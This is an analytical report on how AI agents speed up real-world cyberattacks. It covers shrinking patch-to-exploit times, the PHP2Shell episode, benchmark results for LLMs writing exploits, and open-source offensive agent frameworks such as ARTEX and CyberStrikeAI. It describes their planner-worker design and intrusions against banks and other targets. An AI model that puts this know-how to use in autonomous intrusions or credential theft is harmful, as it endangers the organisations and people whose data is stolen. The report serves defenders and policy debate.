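The date of the first *known* attack usually moves earlier, because investigators find older attacks more often than they withdraw reports of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns in its review of 2025 zero-days that its numbers may change as past incidents come to light, and that it may not see all exploitation. A security company that doubles its number of decoy servers will probably notice attacks sooner, and its measured average time to exploit will then fall even if attackers are no faster.

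Recent years can also look faster than they really are because some of their slow cases may not have happened yet. If attackers first use an August 2026 flaw in the summer of 2027, today's figures will not include it, whereas the slow cases from 2019 have had years to appear. A fair comparison would use the same cut-off for every year, for example by counting only attacks in the first six months after each patch.

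The five-day average also leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are nearly all of them. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, or about one in 431. So the average doesn't mean that a typical patch leads to an attack within a week.

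### From 63 days to less than zero

Mandiant has published the best-known series on the average time from patch to exploit. The average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 44 days for 2020 and 2021, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023. In *Google confirms AI built a zero day for mass exploitation*, the security company Zafran cites Mandiant's latest annual report and describes a fall from 63 days to "negative territory" in seven years, meaning that exploitation now comes before the patch on average.

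That annual report, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of cases, compared with 11% for phone calls that trick staff into helping. But Mandiant's clients are mostly organisations that skilled attackers considered worth targeting, so its cases may include more zero-days than a small website would face.

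Installing patches quickly can prevent most attacks even when the average time from patch to exploitation is negative. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws, one of them 60 days before its patch and the others two, five and 13 days after theirs. The average is (−60 + 2 + 5 + 13) / 4 = −10 days, but an owner who installs every patch within a day is still safe from three of the four. The average can also fall because zero-days make up more of the total, even if attackers are no faster at turning patches into exploits.

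VulnCheck, a company that catalogues exploited flaws, avoids this problem by counting the share of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure. That share rose from about 24% of the flaws it first saw exploited in 2024 to about 29% of those in 2025. VulnCheck's figures support the direction of Mandiant's series but suggest a more gradual change. In about seven cases out of ten, the first known attack still came after disclosure, when a patch can help.

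### Google's counts for 2026

It is unclear how unusual Google's count of 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026 was. Otto gives 11 a month for "earlier in 2026", whereas Markovic gives 11 as the monthly average for 2026, in an analysis that ran to the end of August. If Markovic is right, the eight months had about 88 zero-days in total, and the seven months before August averaged (88 − 22) / 7 ≈ 9.4, slightly above the 2025 average of eight. August may be the start of a steep rise or just a bad month, and Otto gives no count for September or October.

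Systems like exploit_agent need a patch to work from, so zero-days are the wrong flaws for judging them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, provides better evidence, covering disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Its analysts attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*.

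The published averages only partly support this. The total rose from about 10.6 exploited flaws a month to 17.6, an increase of seven. If both counts come from the same list, zero-days account for roughly three of those seven (rising from eight to 11) and n-days for the other four. The averages are rounded enough that the true split could be even. But n-days grew much faster in proportion, from fewer than three a month to between six and seven.

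The kind of flaw attackers exploited changed more than the total number. Google rates a flaw High Risk if an exploit for it would do notable damage, work reliably and usually work on a wide scale. Attackers exploited 28 such flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, which is four times as many per month. An automated system would do best with these flaws, but so would a person looking for easy targets.

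Two cases show how short the interval can be. In February, BeyondTrust, whose software lets support staff control computers remotely, disclosed a flaw that an AI research agent called Hacktron had found. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more were within a week. Attackers were already using the two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software when the company disclosed them in August. Riley reports that Huntress and other researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day, and that the campaign that hit hundreds of organisations began four days after disclosure. The attackers behind it could apparently have been ready about three days earlier.

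### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The two flaws that PHP's makers patched on 21 October, soon known as PHP2Shell, were much harder to exploit. They were in the PHP language itself, which about 70% of websites use, and could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's technology discovered the flaws and that governments and companies around the world took websites offline the same day. Japanese banks were among them, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

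CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), based on data from the company's own network of firewalls, reports that details of the flaws and a sample exploit leaked on 20 October. At 10:37 UTC the next morning, one of the company's sensors blocked an attempt to use the flaws. The official descriptions followed at 13:34 and the patch at 14:00. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon later found attempts from 17 October in its records.

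If the first attempt counts as exploitation, the time to exploit was minus four days. But on 26 October CrowdSec still knew of no publicly confirmed compromise. That same day, Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) described a successful exploit against a decoy server belonging to the researcher Adel Karimi. Counting to that report gives about plus five days. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, and those break-ins must have begun before the report. An average could therefore include this pair of flaws at anything from −4 to about +5 days, depending on what an analyst accepts as exploitation.

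The episode is also a poor test of patch comparison, because whoever made the attempts on 17 October had no patch to compare, and attackers did not need one after the leak on 20 October.

#### Hundreds of exploits, few of which worked

Hundreds of supposed exploits followed the patch, and Google's analysts complained of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't" (quoted in Markovic). Spencer McIntyre, who leads exploit development at VulnCheck, also tested them and called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional" in an interview for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). The security company Sansec found that the public exploits failed against a default PHP installation.

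Most of the exploits failed because of a protection called address space layout randomisation. It moves a program's data to different places in memory each time the program starts, so an attacker doesn't know which addresses to target. Many worked only on a developer's test machine or with unusual settings. A language model can write plausible code in a few minutes, and the people who published it had often not tried it on an ordinary server, or didn't care whether it worked there. VulnCheck did find a way past the protection on realistic systems, but McIntyre said this was "far from trivial".

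Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had counted millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked. CrowdSec recorded 1,187 internet addresses sending attack requests in the first five days. The known techniques need several requests to the same server, but half of those addresses sent just one, and only 24 sent ten or more to a single sensor. Most of the senders were probably testing or looking for vulnerable machines.

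Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at Expel, told Greig that companies were using "exploitation" to mean both targeted attacks by skilled groups, probably working for states, and mass attempts with code that could not work. He had seen evidence only of the mass attempts. He also warned that attackers' scans had probably given them lists of vulnerable servers to attack once somebody released a reliable exploit.

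Worthless exploits are now common after any well-publicised disclosure. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck's researchers reviewed more than 20,000 public exploits and write-ups in 2025 and another 17,800 by mid-August 2026, about 40% more per month. The most common reason they rejected an entry on GitHub, where programmers share code, was that it contained no exploit. A count of published exploits is therefore a bad measure of danger. Worthless exploits also take up defenders' time, because somebody has to establish that each one is harmless.

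In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the profession overreacted. In hindsight, most websites had at least several days to install the patch. But the argument that the alarm was excessive is based on published exploits, and the attackers who got into the 24 firewalls evidently had a better one that they kept secret. Nobody deciding on 21 October whether to take a bank offline could have known how many such attackers there were.

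### What models achieve in experiments

In an experiment, unlike in a real attack, researchers know what the model had to work with and whether its exploit worked. GPT-4's 87% score in the 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the open-source models of the time and commercial scanning programs all scored zero on the same flaws.

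Later tests used more flaws, and some produced lower scores. *FORGE* (2026) summarises several of them. In CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best set-up exploited 13% when the agents knew about the flaw beforehand. CVE-GENIE, a system of agents, tried to exploit 841 flaws in software written in 22 programming languages. It rebuilt each vulnerable program on an isolated virtual machine, attacked it, and checked for a hidden marker that only a successful attack could reach. It succeeded with 51% of the flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

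The gap between 13% and 51% is weak evidence of progress, because the two tests used different flaws, agents and definitions of success. CVE-GENIE failed roughly 410 times. In 110 of those cases it could not get the old software running, in 198 it ran out of time or money, and in 52 it hit other technical errors. These 360 cases make up most of its failures, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score. A criminal also has less need to rebuild the vulnerable software, since the victims are already running it, although testing an exploit on them risks detection.

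*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) comes closest to what exploit_agent does. Its agents tried to reproduce n-days in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers. They had one attempt at each flaw at each of two settings, "Medium" and "XHigh", which presumably control how much the model reasons. At Medium they reproduced 47 flaws, and each success took 19 minutes and cost $2.57 on average. At XHigh they reproduced 56, with averages of 12 minutes and $2.49, and the slowest success took 34 minutes. Including failed attempts, the average cost per flaw was $4.70 at Medium and $4.00 at XHigh.

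These costs are far below what an attacker can earn from a break-in. At $4 each, trying to exploit all 10,740 flaws disclosed in August 2026 would cost about $43,000. Many of those flaws would be harder or easier to exploit than kernel flaws, and trying them all would make little sense, but a moderately successful criminal group could afford it.

However, the agents in *Patch-to-PoC* only had to show that the flaw was real, and making the system misbehave can be enough for that. To break in, an attacker also has to turn the misbehaviour into control of the machine, with its protections switched on. Most of the public PHP exploits failed at that second step.

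The best current models can often manage it too. *SoK* (2026), a review of what models had demonstrated by 7 November, describes a test on flaws in browser engines, the heavily protected parts of web browsers that display pages and run their code. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed complete exploits about as often as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model known for its hacking ability. GLM 5.3 came out in August, so attackers have had access to a model this good at writing exploits for at least three months.

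### What a shorter interval costs the owners

Suppose that half of the machines still unpatched receive the patch every *h* days. After *h* days half of them are still open to attack, after 2*h* days a quarter, and so on. If a working exploit arrives *t* days after the patch, the share still open is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

The table gives this share for three groups of owners. The first two columns use Mandiant's averages for 2018–2019 and for 2023. The last two show the share if attackers needed only a day and only six hours, respectively.

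| Half of the remaining machines patched every | Exploit after 63 days | After 5 days | After 1 day | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0% | 3% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 days | 1% | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| 30 days | 23% | 89% | 98% | 99% |

If an exploit takes five days to develop, about 30 of every 1,000 schools that patch at the one-day rate are still unpatched when it is ready, compared with about 710 of every 1,000 that patch at the ten-day rate. If it takes six hours, those numbers rise to about 840 and 980. The change makes little difference to the slower schools because most of them were already exposed, but it exposes 27 times as many of the faster ones. The faster schools are still slightly safer, but they lose most of the protection that quick patching used to give them.

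Which owners lose most when the interval shrinks depends on how short it already was. When it fell from 63 days to five, the ten-day group suffered most, with the share still unpatched rising from 1% to 71%, while owners who patched at the one-day rate were barely affected. The most careful owners are affected only if the interval falls further, to a day or less. Researchers produced their PaperCut exploits in roughly that time, and the experiments suggest that some exploits take only minutes to write.

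The formula assumes that patching starts at once and continues at a steady rate, and that the exploit works the first time, reaches every machine as soon as it exists, and meets no other defenses. In practice, attackers need hours or days to work through a long list of targets, which gives some owners time to patch. The patching rate also varies, because automatic overnight updates fix many machines at once and alarming headlines speed up patching. Some machines never get the patch, so the share of vulnerable machines never reaches zero. With PHP, a patched server keeps running the old version until someone restarts it.

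The PHP episode gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. On 22 October Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 41 million public PHP services on affected versions and about one million on a fixed version. If that was one day after the patch, about 2.4% had updated, which corresponds to an *h* of about 29 days. One day is a short period to judge from, and some of those servers run versions too old to receive updates. Still, even after a worldwide alarm, the average PHP server seems to have been patched at a pace closer to the bottom row than the top one.

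For a zero-day, *t* is zero or less and every row reads 100%.

### How much of the change is due to AI

AI can explain very little of the fall from 63 days to five, because the fall was over by the end of 2023. Models could help with code by then, but the first notable study of agents exploiting known flaws had not yet appeared. Other causes drove most of the fall, and they may still be making exploitation faster.

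One possible explanation for the shorter average time to exploit is that attackers have turned increasingly to firewalls and other business equipment, which face the internet directly and often carry no security software of their own. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* reports 43 zero-days in such business technology in 2025, 48% of the total and a record. Companies that sell spyware to governments have also become heavy users of zero-days. Both changes lower the average even if nobody is turning patches into exploits any faster.

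Attackers are also better organised. Mandiant found that the median time between one group breaking in and another using the access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups now arrange the handover in advance instead of advertising the access on criminal markets. This interval is different from time to exploit, but it shows how much ordinary division of labour can speed up attacks.

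CrowdSec saw something similar after the PHP patch, when 405 new addresses joined the attack within five hours on 22 October. Of these, 72% had attacked an earlier flaw, React2Shell, in the previous 90 days. CrowdSec concluded that a single known fleet of machines had switched targets in a morning. Its owners already had the machines and the scanning software, so they needed only a new exploit.

Defenders' use of AI may also be increasing exploitation. Monthly disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, partly because researchers now use AI to look for them. Of the flaws that Google judged AI had probably found, half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's analysts attribute this largely to researchers pointing their agents at sensitive software. Each disclosure gives attackers another flaw to work on, and those found by AI tend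 to be more useful to them. An AI agent found the BeyondTrust flaw, for example, but neither Markovic nor Greig suggests that the attackers used AI to exploit it.

The direct evidence that attackers use AI to write exploits faster comes from a few cases, mainly exploit_agent and the PaperCut campaign, and AI's role in the PaperCut campaign is inferred. On the overall trend, Google's analysts wrote only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to use AI on patches and announcements. That caution seems right because, although the experiments show that AI could have caused much of this year's rise in exploited n-days and the timing fits, the growing number of serious disclosures would have caused some of it by itself.

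Better data could separate the two explanations. AI that reads patches should help most with open-source web applications, where anyone can see the changed lines, and less with a firewall whose maker releases only machine code. It should also help most when nobody has published an exploit to copy. If AI is the main reason time to exploit is falling, it should be falling fastest for open-source flaws without a public exploit. A similar fall for every kind of product would point to better-organised attackers, or to investigators who notice attacks sooner.

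## Open-source penetration-testing agents used in real intrusions

The owner of exploit_agent had to put the system together, connect the models and keep everything running. Many attackers now skip that work by downloading complete agent frameworks that security testers have published for free. These frameworks start with an organisation and look for any way in, whereas exploit_agent starts with a patch and looks for websites that lack it.

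On 30 October, about two weeks before the exploit_agent report, GTIG and Mandiant published Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against such tools, which it calls "agentic offensive frameworks". The intrusions with these frameworks are better evidence of what agents do once inside a website, because the exploit_agent server revealed little about that.

### A planner, several workers and a shared map

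ARTEX is the best known of the frameworks. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's threat-research team, Talos, explains its design. An operator names a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework records the machines and weaknesses they find, along with their progress, in a shared graph that links related facts. The planner can use these results to decide what to try next.

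Suppose the school hires a tester who uses such a framework to find out whether a stranger can change pupils' marks. The planner might first have one worker list the school's machines and another identify the software on each. They find the website and an old library server. The server has nothing to do with marks, but it is now on the list, so the planner sends a worker to test it. That worker finds a file where a teacher once saved a password. Another worker tries the password on the website and gets in. The tester can now report a route to the marks, although a report on the library server alone might have rated it a minor problem.

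The map helps because a long test produces far more text than a language model can usefully process at once. A new agent can take over a task without rereading everything, and workers don't have to repeat each other's failed attempts. Several workers can also run at the same time.

The workers do much of their job with existing tools. Cisco Talos found the frameworks using free scanning programs that testers have had for years, along with commercial services that map the internet. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects an outside one, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. ARTEX can therefore improve when an AI company releases a better model, even if nobody changes the framework.

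Defenders want such tools because conventional tests are slow and expensive. A few experts may spend a week on one organisation, so many organisations pay for a test once a year or never. A test in January cannot find a mistake that an update introduces in March. Ordinary scanners can run every night, but somebody has to sort through their false alarms. Agents can take over that job, as AXE's do.

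### Five frameworks and their users

A developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published **ARTEX** on GitHub in July 2026. The developer wanted to help organisations test and improve their security, according to *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers were using ARTEX by August.

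Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the tool. Microsoft links Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon to China, and Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet to North Korea. The other two have "Storm" names, which Microsoft gives to groups it has not yet fully identified. Salt Typhoon had broken into large American telephone companies long before ARTEX existed. Microsoft found that the groups used ARTEX to speed up things they already did, such as exploring networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

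**CyberStrikeAI** is older and had a larger following. A developer known as Ed1s0nZ had published it by early 2026. Its makers advertise a single workspace for planning, running and supervising a test and keeping the evidence. By March, attackers had used it against Fortinet's FortiGate business firewalls. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought it in late September.

The most detailed case comes from TrendAI, the business-security division of Trend Micro, which examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. On one server, CyberStrikeAI had divided the work among 44 agents, whose jobs ranged from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports. Over a short period in October, the agents tested weaknesses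 at at least 19 identifiable organisations, 16 or more of them Japanese. The platform filed a report on each in the same format, much as it would for a client.

TrendAI describes the activity against the 19 organisations as "validation activity", which means checking whether suspected weaknesses were real. The term does not mean that the attackers stole from all 19. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found CyberStrikeAI in use at a later stage of an attack on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. After breaking in, the attackers used it to go from looking around to controlling the whole domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and computers. Attackers usually leave a small program on a victim's machine to carry out their orders. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) quotes Kaspersky's researchers as writing that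 with CyberStrikeAI this program "ceases to be a simple tool" for that purpose.

**HexStrike AI**, which a developer called 0x4m4 published in 2025, is more a toolkit than a full team of agents. It lets an ordinary AI assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, operate security tools through a standard connection. In September 2025, the security company Check Point reported that criminals on underground forums claimed to be using it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix's network equipment. *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes* (Groyz, 2026) cites a more serious case from GTIG's May report, in which an attacker with suspected links to China used HexStrike and another framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology company. HexStrike kept a map of the company's exposed systems and switched between reconnaissance tools by itself, while Strix looked for flaws and checked them.

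**PentAGI**, which a team called VXControl published in 2025, has a web page where the operator can watch the agents and see the chain of attack as a graph. In November Google reported that attackers had used a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses.

**CAIRN** is the most obscure of the five. Google reported its use in intrusion activity against targets that included a US aerospace organisation. Neither Otto nor Matthews identifies CAIRN's author or says whether the attackers got into the organisation. The Asian case is weaker evidence of harm, since a scan may not lead to a break-in.

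Google has named all five frameworks across more than one report. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) lists CyberStrikeAI among those named in the November edition, but the best evidence of how attackers use it comes from other companies.

| Framework | Who published it | When Google named it | Fullest accounts of its misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Autumn-27, July 2026 | October and November 2026 | Mandiant, FBI, Microsoft |
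| CyberStrikeAI | Ed1s0nZ, by early 2026; later ThreatBook | November 2026 | TrendAI, Kaspersky |
| HexStrike AI | 0x4m4, 2025 | May 2026 | GTIG |
| PentAGI | VXControl, 2025 | November 2026 | GTIG |
| CAIRN | Unclear | November 2026 | GTIG |

Cisco Talos also describes Hephaestus, which an operator can control through Telegram, and Google found a group linked to China building its own framework.

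### What ARTEX did inside victims' networks

According to Mandiant's October account, as retold by Lazzaroni, the attackers in one campaign got deep into a victim's environment in fifteen minutes. Mandiant also recorded 27 events in 23 seconds as ARTEX tested its permissions in Amazon's cloud.

That is one event every 0.85 seconds, but the burst may have done no damage by itself. The FBI describes ARTEX testing a compromised account with requests that check whether an action would be allowed, without carrying it out. If all 27 events were of this kind, they changed nothing. A person who needed 20 seconds for each check would have taken nine minutes, but an ordinary script could have sent all 27 as fast as ARTEX did. An agent saves more time afterwards, because it can read the answers and begin the next step at once, while a person might stop to look something up or sleep.

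At least one attack by AI agents took less than fifteen minutes. In February, five months before Autumn-27 published ARTEX, Groyz wrote about agents that compromised an Amazon cloud environment in eight. Cloud services probably suit agents well, because customers control them through standard, documented commands. Most of what an agent learns from using one company's Amazon account also applies to the next company's. A school's network is likely to be less predictable, since it may include servers that staff have forgotten.

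The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting a victim to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. This is longer than Mandiant's fifteen minutes but consistent with it, since the FBI's figure includes the time spent getting in and Mandiant's may not. Both figures describe fast cases and show what ARTEX can do under good conditions. Nobody has published its typical time or the share of its attacks that failed, so the figures can't be used to estimate what an average victim should expect.

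Some of the attacks did a great deal of harm. The best-known campaign hit South Korean banks, at least nine of which disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local reports from late September. According to the FBI, the attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from the country's financial institutions. The American security company CrowdStrike concluded that the likely attacker had used both ARTEX and Claude Code, so the campaign's results may not be due to ARTEX alone.

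In another case, attackers using ARTEX compromised customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that keeps copies of businesses' data. This gave them access to more than 2,250 "downstream tenants", the separate accounts of organisations that depended on those customers. Attackers could reach thousands of organisations through a single supplier long before AI agents existed, but agents can trace the connections between companies persistently and at little cost. The library server in the example would be a typical target, since the FBI warns that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees.

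The FBI's alert also describes failures. ARTEX agents listed more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines, but security software blocked attempts to move to the servers that control such directories. Counts of events, requests or listed accounts are therefore a poor measure of how close an attacker came to anything valuable.

### The spread from Asia, and how to count it

Marchive (2026), in *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*, writes that the present wave began in Asia in September, which is consistent with the attacks on the South Korean banks. The CyberStrikeAI campaign against Japan followed in October, and its operator also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In November, Kaspersky published its report on Africa and Latin America, and Google published its report on the aerospace organisation. Later that month, the Swiss and Italian cybersecurity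 agencies warned of automated attacks with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN and PentAGI.

September is better understood as the month when the attacks became hard to overlook, because cases may not have become public in the order they happened. The FBI traces malicious use of ARTEX to August, and HexStrike had reached a Japanese company by May. Banks have to tell their customers about stolen data, whereas a company that loses designs to spies may keep quiet or never find out.

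Several companies have tried to measure how widely the frameworks have spread by scanning the internet for their control pages. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public in early November. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre said the number of AI agents accessible over the internet had almost doubled since October.

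These are counts of installations, and many may belong to honest testers, students or people who tried the tool once and left it running. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found more than 1,400 exposed ARTEX installations, at least a tenth of which were in use alongside other malicious tools. At least about 140 installations were therefore suspicious. The true number could be much higher, because an attacker may run nothing else on the machine, and a careful one would not leave the control page open.

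A few operators can also do a lot of work. The 44 agents in the Japanese case ran on a platform that may have had a single user, so the number of installations is a poor guide to the number of victims. A better measure would be the share of investigated break-ins that involved one of these frameworks. Mandiant could calculate that from its own cases, but a figure for 2026 probably won't appear before its next annual report.

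### The argument over publishing the tools

People in computer security have argued about free attack tools for decades. Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits, has been free since 2003, and both testers and criminals use it. Its defenders have always said that criminals will obtain such tools anyway, and that system owners who can't try an attack have to take someone else's word that their defences work. *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) compares ARTEX with Metasploit and with Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks. Attackers adopted all three, but ARTEX much faster than the others.

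Open-source frameworks have benefits for defenders. A small charity that can't afford a consultant can use one for free. Anyone can read the code to learn what traces the agents leave and to check that the tool doesn't secretly send a client's weaknesses to its author. These benefits are largest for organisations with some technical staff. The school in the example would gain little from a free framework if its chemistry teacher had no time to install it or fix the weaknesses it found.

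A free framework may put difficult attacks within reach of people who couldn't have carried them out before. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise conduct complex attacks on several targets at once. The Italian agency warned that even loosely organised attackers can now reach a level that used to require skilled staff. CrowdStrike predicts that low-skilled hackers will become much more dangerous over the next 12 months (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*).

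The running costs are low enough to make this plausible. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports AI bills of up to $1,500 for some ARTEX campaigns, less than many firms would charge for one professional test. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they were cheap. A $1,500 bill might deter a teenager acting out of curiosity, but it probably wouldn't deter someone who expects to sell the data of thousands of bank customers.

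But the published evidence that these tools speed up attacks is stronger than the evidence that they help unskilled attackers. Many of the identified users were experienced. Salt Typhoon already knew how to break into networks, and Microsoft describes ARTEX as accelerating existing work. Among TrendAI's three Japanese cases, only the CyberStrikeAI operator handed the whole process over to AI. In the second, a person led the attack and used a language model for planning and writing tools. In the third, an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI concluded, much as John Hultquist did, that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

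This evidence has its own bias, because companies that track hackers can identify groups they already know more easily than beginners with no history. The operator's skill is also hard to judge, since victims mainly see the agents' work. Check Point had a better view than most because it could see inside attackers' control pages. It found that an attacker could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little involvement. That suggests the tool takes little skill to run, though its operators may still have been skilled.

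The most important question in the dispute is what these people would have done without ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI. The owner of exploit_agent used a custom-built system, and a competent programmer with a coding assistant could probably build a basic framework in days. Withholding a free one would delay such a person by some time. It would be a bigger obstacle for someone who can follow installation instructions but couldn't design the planner, connect the tools or repair the result. The case against open release therefore depends heavily on how many attackers are in this second group, which nobody has counted.

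#### What the maintainers did

Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, about a week after the South Korean attacks became widely known. In a statement, Autumn-27 said the misuse ran "entirely counter to my original intent", denied any responsibility for illegal acts and announced that the project would continue as closed source, with no more public versions or support.

By then ARTEX had an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars on GitHub, roughly equivalent to bookmarks, and others had copied it. A month later Check Point still found 1,608 live installations. The FBI also mentions modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. Withdrawal ended the original author's updates, which may matter as the software ages, but honest testers were the most likely to respect the author's wishes.

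ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI about six months after the attacks on FortiGate firewalls became public, and kept the free version available for roughly two months. On 26 November it removed the project from GitHub, where the software had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks (copies that other people control). ThreatBook said it had seen attackers around the world using such tools, including CyberStrikeAI, and told users to question the safety of any remaining copies. It now offers a closed edition with more features to "verified enterprises only".

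That warning is sensible, because someone could easily hide malicious code in a copy of a hacking tool. It also steers users towards the paid product. Verification should keep out some criminals, but a small charity or a school may not qualify as an enterprise or be able to pay. The free version's disappearance is a loss for any that had the staff to use it.

#### What the code hosts and Microsoft did

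Several people were still distributing copies of ARTEX on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, in late November. Cox asked them about requests to take the copies down, and one answer became the title of Cox's second article, *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026).

GitHub faced this question in 2021, when it removed a researcher's exploit for flaws in Microsoft's email software and many security specialists accused it of protecting its owner. It then changed its rules to explicitly allow security tools with both good and bad uses. It kept the right to restrict them in rare cases, when attackers use GitHub itself to deliver an attack. ARTEX fits that exception poorly, because an attacker can download it once and run it elsewhere. GitHub could remove the known copies anyway, but it would have to explain why Metasploit may stay, and the copies on other sites would remain.

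Marchive (2026), in *Test d'intrusion*, notes that ARTEX also drew a reaction from Microsoft's global chief information security officer. Nine days after that article, Microsoft's threat analysts published their account of the six groups as guidance for defenders. Microsoft is thus warning customers about a tool that its own subsidiary helps to distribute.

The history of Cobalt Strike suggests that restricting access can work to some extent. Its makers sold it only to customers they had checked, but criminals widely used cracked copies. In 2023 Microsoft and Fortra, its owner, obtained an American court order against servers running these copies. Two years later Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies it saw in use had fallen by 80%. Fortra could argue that the copies infringed its rights, but open-source developers have usually given everyone permission to copy their tools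 and can't easily withdraw it from people who already have the code.

A developer who hasn't yet published a framework has more options, such as keeping the code private and running the tests as an online service. Before testing the school's website, the service could ask the school to put a secret code on its home page, which only someone in control of the site can do. An open-source framework could include the same check, but an attacker would delete it. However, the school would have to trust the service with a list of its weaknesses, and a break-in there would expose every client.

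## The credential-theft campaign completed in under six hours

Criminals may not need a ready-made framework. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker assembled a set of AI agents from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions, then used them to steal thousands of credentials. Google described this as "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign in under six hours", according to eSecurity Planet. A credential is anything that lets its holder into an account or system, such as a password or an API key, and harvesting means collecting credentials in bulk, usually from many victims at once.

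Google first published the case on 8 September 2026 in *From Prompting to Autonomy*, the September edition of its AI Threat Tracker. The campaign took place in the second quarter, so it was at least ten weeks old by then, and possibly more than five months old. Google's November report links to the September edition in its first sentence as background on the spread of agent frameworks, but Google bases its claim to a first on exploit_agent.

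The campaign took place between four and a half and seven and a half months before the November report. Otto and Riley don't say when exploit_agent started working, so both systems may have been running at the same time. The two editions therefore don't show that attackers needed only two months to progress from stealing passwords with agents to writing exploits with them.

### The order of events

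The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, the computers and storage it rents from a provider. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, CyberInsider and SiliconANGLE all describe the attacker breaking in and then setting up AI agents. ITPro's opening sentence attributes the break-in to the agents too, but it is probably loosely worded. None of the three articles explains how the attacker got in. It may have taken real skill, or only a password that an employee had left exposed.

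The attacker then built the framework in the victim's cloud. The prompt described what to build, and the chatbot presumably wrote most of the code. The playbooks were Markdown files, which are ordinary text with simple marks for headings and lists. A playbook lists tasks in order, with some advice on what to do if something fails. ITPro describes the playbooks as preconfigured, so the attacker probably wrote them, or had a model write them, before the six hours began.

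The agents scanned other organisations' systems for weaknesses and collected credentials. They managed the scans, fixed errors and changed IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) without an operator.

Fixing errors can save a lot of time. An ordinary scanning program might crash overnight because one website sent an unexpected reply, and stay down until its owner woke up. An agent can read the error message, correct the program and carry on. Changing addresses helps because websites and security companies block an address that sends too many suspicious requests.

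| Step | Who did it | Within the six hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the cloud infrastructure | The attacker | Probably not |
| Writing the playbooks | The attacker, perhaps with a model's help | Probably not |
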